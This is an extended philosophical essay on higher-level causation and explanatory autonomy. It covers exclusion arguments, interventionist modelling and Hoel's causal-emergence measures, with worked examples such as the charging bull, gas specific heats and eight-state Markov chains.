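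Suppose M makes a difference to B, and P is M's actual realiser. The causal relation is realisation-insensitive if, in at least some of the nearest cases without P, M is still present with a different realiser and B still happens. P then fails the second condition, that B would not have happened without P, so P is not a cause of B. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. The reverse, upwards exclusion, is the kind Kim had in mind, and it can also occur. If the bull charges only at crimson, and a scarlet cape was an equally near possibility, then the cape's being crimson, rather than its being red, causes the charge.

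List and Menzies apply the result to an experiment by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which recorded single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes the target they intend to reach for. A computer program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would choose, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing. The neural signal for an intention was an average firing rate, and many sequences of firing give the same rate. List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and the particular sequence did not, since another sequence that realised the same intention would have led to the same reach. The program's success supports this only indirectly. A direct test would vary the sequence while keeping the rate constant.

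But an average firing rate is also a property of neurons. If the intention is accompanied by a distinctive rate, a neuroscientist can cite that rate as the cause without mentioning intentions, and the rate has about the right amount of detail. List and Menzies' result excludes one particular sequence of firings as the cause, but it doesn't exclude every neural cause. More generally, if M makes the difference to B, so does the region of all M's realisers, whether a psychologist, an economist or a physicist describes it. Downwards exclusion therefore shows that the most detailed physical description often fails to identify the cause. It doesn't show that economics has causes missing from physics, unless the region has no physical description.

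### Causes with too much detail

It sounds odd to say that taking exactly 150 milligrams did not cause the patient's recovery. In *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake considers the principle that whatever is causally sufficient for an effect is a cause of it. If this principle is true, the crimson colour caused the charge even though it was more specific than necessary. Weslake adds that the evidence for sufficient physical conditions also appears to be evidence for physical causes, and List and Menzies would often have to deny that there are such causes.

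One can accept this objection and still reject Kim's argument. If overly specific properties are causes, then the red and the crimson both caused the charge, and neither excluded the other. List and Menzies would have to give up downwards exclusion, but higher-level properties could still be causes. The claim that overly specific properties are causes needs some restriction, though, as the example of the contraceptive pills shows. A complete microstate of an economy has the same defect, since it guarantees the hoarding but also includes irrelevant details, such as the position of every molecule in the bankers' shoes. Perhaps the best response is to say that the microstate contains a cause, and to use proportionality to identify which part of it matters.

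### Which alternatives count

List and Menzies' results depend on which possibilities count as near. In the next table, the cape is always crimson, and only the bull's habits and the nearest alternative change.

| The bull charges at | Nearest alternative to the crimson cape | Difference-making cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any red | Scarlet, as near as the actual case | Red only |
| Crimson only | Scarlet, as near as the actual case | Crimson only |
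| Crimson only | Scarlet, slightly less near | Both |
| Any red | Green | Both |

In the last row, the matador owns only two capes, one crimson and one green. If he had not used the crimson one, he would have used the green one, and the bull would have stood still. Being crimson therefore makes a difference to whether the bull charges. The bull responds to colours just as it does in the first row, and only the matador's set of capes has changed. Yet by List and Menzies' definition, the relation between red and charging is no longer realisation-insensitive, even though the bull would still charge at any shade of red.

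Their defence is that people expect causal claims to hold even if the circumstances change slightly. In an example from Lewis, a letter of recommendation gets one candidate a job, so another candidate takes a job in a distant city, marries there and has descendants. Without the letter, those descendants would never have lived or died, but we hesitate to say that the letter caused their deaths, because so many small changes would have broken the connection between the two. List and Menzies suggest that special scientists likewise expect their causal relations to hold when the physical realiser changes. That seems right for Gresham's law, since economists would not abandon it if the gold coins had a slightly different crystal structure. This expectation explains why scientists consider some alternatives and ignore others, but it does not determine what happens in the alternatives they consider,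 so it does not make causation a matter of opinion.

The comparison also depends on treating colour as having only two values. "Crimson or not crimson" is a poor guide to the bull's behaviour, but a variable with a separate value for every shade lets us answer every question that "red or not red" does, and more. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall 2016) raises this kind of difficulty for interventionism, the theory that causal claims are about what would happen under experimental interventions. In early versions of the theory, an explanation was better the more questions it answered about what would have happened if things had been different. By that standard, detailed explanations always beat higher-level ones. Woodward has since proposed another standard, conditional irrelevance, which depends on whether the extra detail matters once we know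 the higher-level facts.

### Models that mix levels

Interventionists usually represent causes as variables in a model. To test whether X causes Y, they change X while holding fixed every other variable that is not on a causal route from X to Y. If a model contains both M and its realiser P, this rule requires changing M while holding P fixed, a test that Shapiro and Sober call incoherent. Michael Baumgartner concluded that, on the standard definition of an intervention, no intervention on M is possible, so M causes nothing. Leaving P out of the model does not help, because the definition also requires the intervention to be independent of causes outside the model.

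Woodward exempts the variables on which X supervenes from having to be held fixed. Hoffmann-Kolss argues that this exempts nearly every variable. Suppose that people take an ineffective headache pill with a large glass of water, which helps because many headaches come from dehydration. If 60% of headaches clear up with water and 30% without it, the pill will seem to double the recovery rate unless researchers hold water intake fixed.

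Let "match" be a variable that is 1 if someone takes both the pill and the water or neither, and 0 otherwise. Together, "match" and "water" determine whether the person took the pill, and neither does so alone. "Water" therefore belongs to a set of variables on which "pill" supervenes, so under the rule nobody has to hold "water" fixed. Hoffmann-Kolss shows that the obvious bans on artificial variables like "match" fail to exclude slightly more complicated ones. She thinks that interventionists need a substantive distinction between variables that really underlie another variable and variables that only determine it through a logical trick.

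Weslake changes the rules for building models instead. Variables may appear in the same model only if every combination of their values is possible. The pill and the water can vary independently, so they can appear in the same model, and researchers must hold the water fixed. M and P cannot appear in the same model, because P without M is impossible, so researchers do not hold P fixed. The requirement that interventions be independent of other causes then applies only within models that obey this rule.

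Hoffmann-Kolss grants that this is technically better than the exemption, but says that it depends on a controversial view of possibility. The period of a pendulum is

T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum one metre long therefore takes about 2 seconds to swing there and back. By the laws of nature, the length guarantees the period. If that kind of guarantee kept variables out of the same model, the length could never count as a cause of the period. Weslake therefore has to say that a pendulum with the wrong period is possible in a sense in which P without M is not.

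This distinction looks natural for phase space, because σ relates a microstate to its cell at one moment, while the laws of motion relate states at different times. But List and Menzies describe supervenience as a contingent fact about worlds like ours, so P could, in the widest sense of possibility, occur without M. M and P could then appear in one model, and M would make no further difference once P was fixed. Weslake regards this as the dualist's problem, because dualists deny that the physical facts strictly guarantee the mental ones. Physicalists can use his solution only if they accept that guarantee.

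Hoffmann-Kolss also sees a practical drawback to banning mixed models. Biologists and social scientists often study large networks of causes at several levels, in which some variables supervene on others.

### Forgeries and pocket calculators

Kim's argument and most replies to it assume that the physical state sufficient for the effect also guarantees M. This is false of money, as we saw with the perfect forgery. A vending machine that accepts a genuine banknote because of the physical state of the note's paper and ink would also accept the forgery. Shapiro and Sober's reply cannot be used here, because we can change the higher-level property while holding the immediate physical cause fixed, and the effect stays the same.

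Weslake shows that an interventionist can still call such a property a cause by choosing another model. If we leave the paper and ink out of the model and hold the issuing bank, the law and the note's history fixed, the only way to change whether the object is money is to change the object itself, for example by bleaching it blank. The machine then rejects it, so being money makes a difference in this model. On the interventionist definition Weslake uses, a property is a cause if it counts as one in at least one model.

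Weslake thinks this counts too many higher-level properties as causes. What a pocket calculator's symbols mean depends on its physical state and on how people interpret it. By the same reasoning, the meaning would cause the calculator's output, which seems wrong. In other cases with the same structure, the higher-level property does seem to be a cause. Only the oxygen in air helps a match burn, but we still say that the presence of air helped to cause the flame. He concludes that interventionists have yet to explain what separates minds from calculators.

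In the case of Gresham's law, whether List and Menzies' two conditions are met depends on which property is taken to be the cause. Hoarders respond to the value they expect money to keep, so they would hoard gold just the same if some of the paper notes in circulation were undetected forgeries. Being money in the strict sense that depends on a note's origin therefore fails the second condition, but being accepted as money at a fixed rate may well meet both.

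## Degrees of autonomy and attempts to measure them

Economists can say that people hoard whichever money they expect to keep its value without mentioning paper, silver or the charges in a bank's memory chips. Whether they lose anything by leaving these details out depends on whether the details would make any further difference. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, turns this thought into a definition. Let E be the effect to be explained, X the macro-variables and Y the micro-variables. Y is conditionally irrelevant to E, given X, if three things are true:

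1. Some interventions on X change E.
2. Some interventions on Y change E.
3. With X held at any given value, no intervention on Y that is consistent with that value changes E.

For a bull that charges at anything red, the shade of the cape matters, because changing crimson to green would stop the charge. But once we know that the cape is red, the exact shade makes no further difference. Unlike the test that Shapiro and Sober called incoherent, testing this is possible, because it involves varying the realiser (the shade) while holding the macro-variable (whether the cape is red) fixed.

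Conditional irrelevance is stronger than multiple realisability, which requires only that different microstates share a macrostate. The two carcinogens in Sober's smoking example both realise smoking, but they give smokers different chances of cancer, so which carcinogen is present is not conditionally irrelevant.

### One gas, several questions

Whether a detail is irrelevant always depends on the effect being explained. For one mole of gas at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules are enough to explain the pressure. It is about 100 kilopascals whether the gas is helium or nitrogen, and for almost every arrangement of the molecules.

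Let E be the heat needed to warm the gas by one degree at constant volume. The same three variables no longer determine E, because a mole of helium needs about 12.5 joules and a mole of nitrogen about 20.8. Nitrogen needs more because its molecules have two atoms and can also store energy by rotating. Adding one number for each kind of gas makes the macro-description sufficient again, and the positions and velocities of individual molecules remain irrelevant.

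Classical mechanics does not explain that number. It predicts about 29.1 joules for nitrogen, because it implies that the two atoms also vibrate along the line between them. Quantum mechanics explains why they hardly vibrate at this temperature. In *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, Woodward mentions specific heats as a case where the classical theory of dilute gases needs information from quantum mechanics. The same macro-description is therefore almost completely autonomous for pressure, but for heating it needs one number from lower-level physics, which it cannot explain.

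Woodward claims only that the macroscopic explanation would be no worse than a microscopic one for someone who could produce both. His critics Brad Weslake and Laura Franklin-Hall ask whether higher-level explanations would still be superior if we had no limits on knowledge or calculation. Woodward doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about this, and says that an explanation must show what the effect depends on. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, even though he had helped create the quantum theory that governs electrons. The later theory of Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained superconductivity by showing what it depends on.

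Autonomy in this sense is not just a matter of what people can write down. Human limits determine which explanations we get to compare, but not whether Y makes a difference once X is fixed. If Y always made a difference, then, as the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff put it, we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer, however much we needed a simpler theory. Woodward also expects many sciences to be only partly autonomous. Facts about neurons probably make a difference to behaviour even when the psychological variables are fixed, and if they do, an explanation that includes both is better than a purely psychological one.

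### Robertson's answer to Loewer

Loewer complained that Fodor's talk of autonomy wavers between methodological autonomy, which may reflect only how hard the equations are, and an extreme metaphysical autonomy, which contradicts the supervenience that Fodor accepted. Robertson builds on Woodward to find a position between these. On her account, which she calls generalised autonomy, a macrofact A is autonomous from a microfact b, given another macrofact B, if

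P(A | b) > P(A) and P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B).

Let A be the fact that the water in a kettle boils, B its temperature of 100 °C at normal pressure, and b the motions of its molecules. The motions make boiling more likely, so physics is relevant. But given the temperature, knowing the exact motions doesn't change the probability of boiling. Probability theorists say that B screens off b from A.

If B is the present macrostate and A the next one, the condition for meshing is that B exactly screens off every microstate in B from A. If the law is probabilistic, this is the condition for lumpability. In the twelve-state cycle, "even" therefore screens off the exact state from the next cell, but "low" does not.

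The definition is compatible with supervenience because it requires b to be relevant. It is also compatible with reduction, because deriving a macroscopic law from physics does not make the irrelevant details relevant, and may show which details are irrelevant. On this definition, autonomy belongs to particular facts rather than whole sciences. Evolutionary biology doesn't need quantum mechanics to explain why European robins migrate, but Robertson says that their navigation mechanism requires a quantum mechanical description.

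Partial autonomy also explains how a higher-level theory can guide physicists. For example, they use black hole thermodynamics to test ideas about quantum gravity. If thermodynamics were compatible with every possible microphysics, it could not provide evidence against any of these ideas.

The approximate equality ("≈") in the definition fails for some microstates. If mixed ink is in one of the rare microstates that lead it to gather back into a drop, the probability that it stays mixed is 0, whereas it is usually almost 1. Robertson adds background conditions to exclude such microstates. This is reasonable if one can state the conditions without mentioning the outcome, for example by requiring the initial microstate to be simple in a specified sense. But Lange's dilemma returns if a condition excludes whichever microstates produce exceptions, because any macroscopic claim would then satisfy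 the definition.

Coin tosses, which Robertson counts as a classic case of autonomy, fit the definition badly. If mechanics is deterministic, the exact microstate gives heads a probability of 0 or 1, and neither is close to 1/2. One could limit b to less exact facts, such as the speed of the toss to the nearest per cent, or follow List and Pivato and refuse to combine microstates with macroscopic chances. Either choice makes the autonomy of coin tosses depend on which physical facts we agree to consider.

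### Irrelevant detail without multiple realisation

If each macrostate had exactly one physical realiser, screening off would be trivial because there would be no further variation to test. Haug argues in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* that a higher-level explanation could still be better, because it could leave out irrelevant detail.

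Haug's simplest example is a sphere that moves in a straight line without rotating. One model describes only its motion along the line. Another adds an equation for rotation and sets the rotation to zero. Both models apply to the same spheres, so neither is more general, but the one without the extra equation better explains where the sphere is.

Haug therefore separates two kinds of abstraction. "Red" is more abstract than "scarlet" because it covers a wider range of colours, and so it applies to more things. "Having a hue" is more abstract than "having a colour" because it leaves out saturation and brightness altogether, yet Haug takes the two to apply to the same things. (This requires us to set aside greys, which have no hue.)

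The same distinction bears on Putnam's square peg. Explaining why it does not fit the round hole requires one length for the peg, one for the hole, and the rigidity of the materials. A microphysical description also has to specify the components, the bonds between them and their angles. A reductionist can join all the peg's possible realisers with "or" to form a property that applies to exactly the same pegs. Haug replies that this long disjunction still mentions bonds and angles, which are irrelevant to the fit.

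One might ask how we could know that the bonds are irrelevant without trying pegs with different bonds. Haug answers that people can discover and confirm that such pegs don't fit without knowing anything about their microstructure. This shows that the microstructure is irrelevant to confirming the generalisation, but it may still be relevant to explaining it, just as doctors knew that aspirin relieves pain long before anyone knew how.

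The example of the sphere is more convincing. It shows that an explanation can improve by omitting something even when it does not become more general. But both of its models belong to physics, so it does not show that the improved explanation has to come from a special science. It also exposes a limit of the phase-space picture, because the two models pick out the same region and no partition can represent the difference between them. Haug concludes that we should distinguish properties more finely than by the possible things that have them, while a reductionist could say that we need only distinguish the descriptions.

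### Effective information

None of these accounts quantifies how much a coarse description gains or loses. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) proposes a measure, effective information, and recommends searching a system's partitions for the one that maximises it. When that partition is coarser than the microscopic description, Hoel calls this causal emergence.

To calculate effective information, imagine putting the system into one of its n states, chosen at random with equal probabilities, and letting it take one step. Effective information is the mutual information between the state X that we set and the state Y that follows:

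EI = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the next state, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know which state we set. Setting the state at random, as in a randomised trial, is meant to capture what the states cause rather than how often they occur. For a coarse description, we choose a cell, with all cells equally likely, and then choose a microstate within it in the same way.

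Hoel's main example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, each with probability 1/7. The eighth state always leads to itself. If we set all eight states equally often, all eight also follow equally often, so H(Y) is 3 bits. Knowing the starting state removes all the uncertainty in one case out of eight, and in the other seven it leaves log₂7 bits. Therefore

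EI = 3 − (7/8) log₂7 ≈ 0.54 bits.

We can also group the first seven states into one cell and put the eighth in another. Each cell always leads to itself. If we set the system to each cell half the time, H(Y) is 1 bit and the current cell leaves no uncertainty about the next, so EI is 1 bit. The two-cell description has a higher EI than the eight-state description. With 999 states that move among themselves and one that stays put, the microscopic EI falls to about 0.011 bits, while the coarse EI is still 1 bit.

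Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line. Suppose the line has eight symbols and scrambles seven of them among themselves. If the sender uses all eight equally often, the receiver will misread most of them. If the sender instead treats the seven as a single symbol, only two symbols are left, but both always arrive correctly.

Effective information is the size of the description, log₂n, multiplied by what Hoel calls effectiveness, which is high when each state has a predictable successor that few other states share. Merging states always reduces the size, but it can raise the effectiveness by more. In the example, size falls from 3 to 1 while effectiveness rises from 0.18 to 1. This can also happen in a deterministic system. Hoel describes six logic gates, each of which turns on only if both its inputs were on. Many of their 64 states lead to the same successor, so the microscopic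 description has 2.43 bits of effective information, while the best coarse one has 3.

In the twelve-state cycle, parity has an exact law but only 1 bit, while the microscopic description has log₂12 ≈ 3.58 bits. A partition can therefore have a law of its own without showing causal emergence. If every state has exactly one successor and no two states share one, no coarser description can have more bits. A finite system with this property, which isolated systems have in classical mechanics, would therefore never show causal emergence. Hoel accepts this, but regards it as an open question whether physical systems meet such a strict condition. The measure could still help scientists choose a scale when the microscopic facts are unknown or too noisy to control.

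### Where the extra information comes from

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, praise Hoel's theory for being precise enough to criticise, and trace its problems to the uniform distribution. Nothing in the system supplies that distribution, and it changes between levels. Setting every state equally often means choosing the large cell seven times out of eight, whereas setting each cell equally often means choosing it half the time. Recalculating the eight-state case with the same probabilities at both levels shows how much this matters:

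| How often we set each state or cell | Information, eight states | Information, two cells |
|---|---|---|
| Each state 1/8 of the time | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Each cell 1/2 of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares 0.54 from the first row with 1 from the second. Within either row, the coarse description has no advantage. This is true in general, because coarse-graining cannot increase mutual information if the starting probabilities stay the same.

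Hoel acknowledges that coarse-graining "warps" the distribution of interventions, and attributes the gain to this. The capacity of a communication line is the most information it can carry with the best choice of symbol frequencies, and coarse descriptions can bring a system closer to its own capacity. One objection is that an experimenter imposes the distribution. Hoel answers that nature may also intervene on a system with regular frequencies. Eberhardt and Lee reply that capacity measures what a system could transmit. A sender who uses the wrong frequencies does not reach the line's capacity, and whether a natural system reaches its own is an empirical question.

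Another criticism concerns what it means to intervene on a cell. The standard example is total cholesterol, which includes a low-density kind that promotes heart disease and a high-density kind that inhibits it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind one raises. Hoel's definition gives a definite answer by averaging over the microstates with equal weights. Eberhardt and Lee object that this is arbitrary. Setting a thermostat to 80 °F produces one microstate, perhaps one close to the state the room was already in, rather than an average of every arrangement of molecules with that temperature, including those in which a few molecules have nearly all the energy.

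Averaging can also make the measure merge states that behave differently. One of Eberhardt and Lee's examples has three states with these probabilities:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Merging states 1 and 2 raises effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so by this measure they should be merged. But merging them hides a difference in where they lead. State 1 is twice as likely as state 2 to lead to state 3, so the merged cell is not lumpable. If the first row is changed to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the two states lead to state 3 with the same probability, and the merged cell has an exact probabilistic law. Yet merging them now lowers effective information from about 0.761 to 0.758 bits, so by this measure they should be kept separate.

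The choice of partition can also depend on how often one observes the system. In another of their examples, states 1 and 2 each lead to state 3 half the time, and state 3 leads to each of them half the time. Over one step, merging states 1 and 2 gives 0.31 bits, against 0.28 for keeping all three states separate. Over two steps, merging gives 0.049 bits against 0.052, so the microscopic description scores higher, even though the merged cell has an exact probabilistic law over both intervals. Eberhardt and Lee prefer to group causes by the probabilities of their effects alone, without assuming how often each cause occurs.

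### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces effective information for two reasons. It relied on the uniform distribution and missed some cases of emergence, and it picked out a single best scale, although brains and computers seem to work at several. The new theory starts from two properties of a cause c and its effect e. Sufficiency is the probability of e given c, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of e when c does not occur. Hoel generalises them to determinism, which is high when states have predictable successors, and specificity, which is high when different states have different successors. Both range from 0 to 1, and one version of the score for a whole description is

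determinism + specificity − 1.

The new score is the effectiveness term from the old theory, without the factor for size. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to any member of its own group. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so there is no emergence by the old measure. The new score is 1/3 for the states and 1 for the groups.

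Hoel now merges states step by step and records how much the score rises each time, rather than choosing a single best description. The total rise is the system's causal emergence, and its "emergent complexity" measures how evenly that rise is spread over the steps. In one pair of eight-state systems, the system whose gains come mostly from the last merger has a complexity of 1.67 bits, and the one with more intermediate structure has 2.07 bits. The microscopic description keeps its own causal contribution, so the macroscopic one no longer excludes it, as it seemed to in the old theory. The method also discards coarse descriptions that are inconsistent with the underlying dynamics, which may rule out some of the mergers Eberhardt and Lee objected to. However, it still follows only one of the many possible paths from fine to coarse descriptions, and Hoel has yet to combine them.

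Hoel still recommends equal probabilities at each scale, but reports that gains appear even with the probabilities observed in the system. The eight-state case shows how this is possible. If we set each microstate equally often, both descriptions carry 0.54 bits. The new score divides this by the size of the description, which is 3 bits for the eight states and 1 bit for the two cells, so it rises from 0.18 to 0.54. The coarse description carries the same information with fewer distinctions, which is much like the efficiency that Shalizi and Moore measured for a gas. Hoel can cite earlier work showing that over a dozen proposed measures of causation depend on sufficiency and necessity. But he needs a further argument to show that a higher average score means additional causation, rather than a more economical description of the same causation.

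### Whether the measures show emergence

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, questions whether effective information measures anything really causal or emergent, and argues that it supports only an epistemic form of causal emergence. The eight-state case makes this plausible. Intervening on the large cell puts the system into one of seven microstates, and the microscopic probabilities then determine everything that follows. An experimenter learns more by choosing interventions this way, but this adds no new cause to the system.

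In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Aaronson took Hoel and colleagues to be claiming that scientific reductionism is false. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that the criticism rested on a misunderstanding. The 2025 paper states that causal emergence can occur in systems that are fully reducible to their microstates, because coarse descriptions reduce the uncertainty in causal relationships. Hoel argues that if all such uncertainty came from ignorance, only a closed model of the whole universe could eliminate it. He adds that nobody could intervene on that universe from outside, so the notion of causation would disappear too. This is a fair defence of using the measure in laboratories, but it helps less with the dispute between Fodor and Kim, who were arguing about a world whose physics is complete.

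*Greater than the parts* reviews another approach, which looks for information about a system's future that one cannot get from its parts. Hoel objects that such measures use the mutual information in observed data, which can depend on how varied the starting states are rather than on what causes what. He also objects to Rosas and colleagues' informational closure, because a coarse description can be closed, and so validly summarize the microscopic dynamics, without adding anything to the causal account. For example, parity in the twelve-state cycle scores 1 on the new measure, but so do the twelve states themselves. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) instead seeks a measure of Yablo's proportionality.

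Calculating any of Hoel's scores for an economy requires the probabilities of moving between its states, and nobody has these at the microscopic level. Woodward's test requires less information. For example, if a government replaces its paper notes with plastic ones at the same fixed exchange rate, economists can check whether people hoard gold as before.
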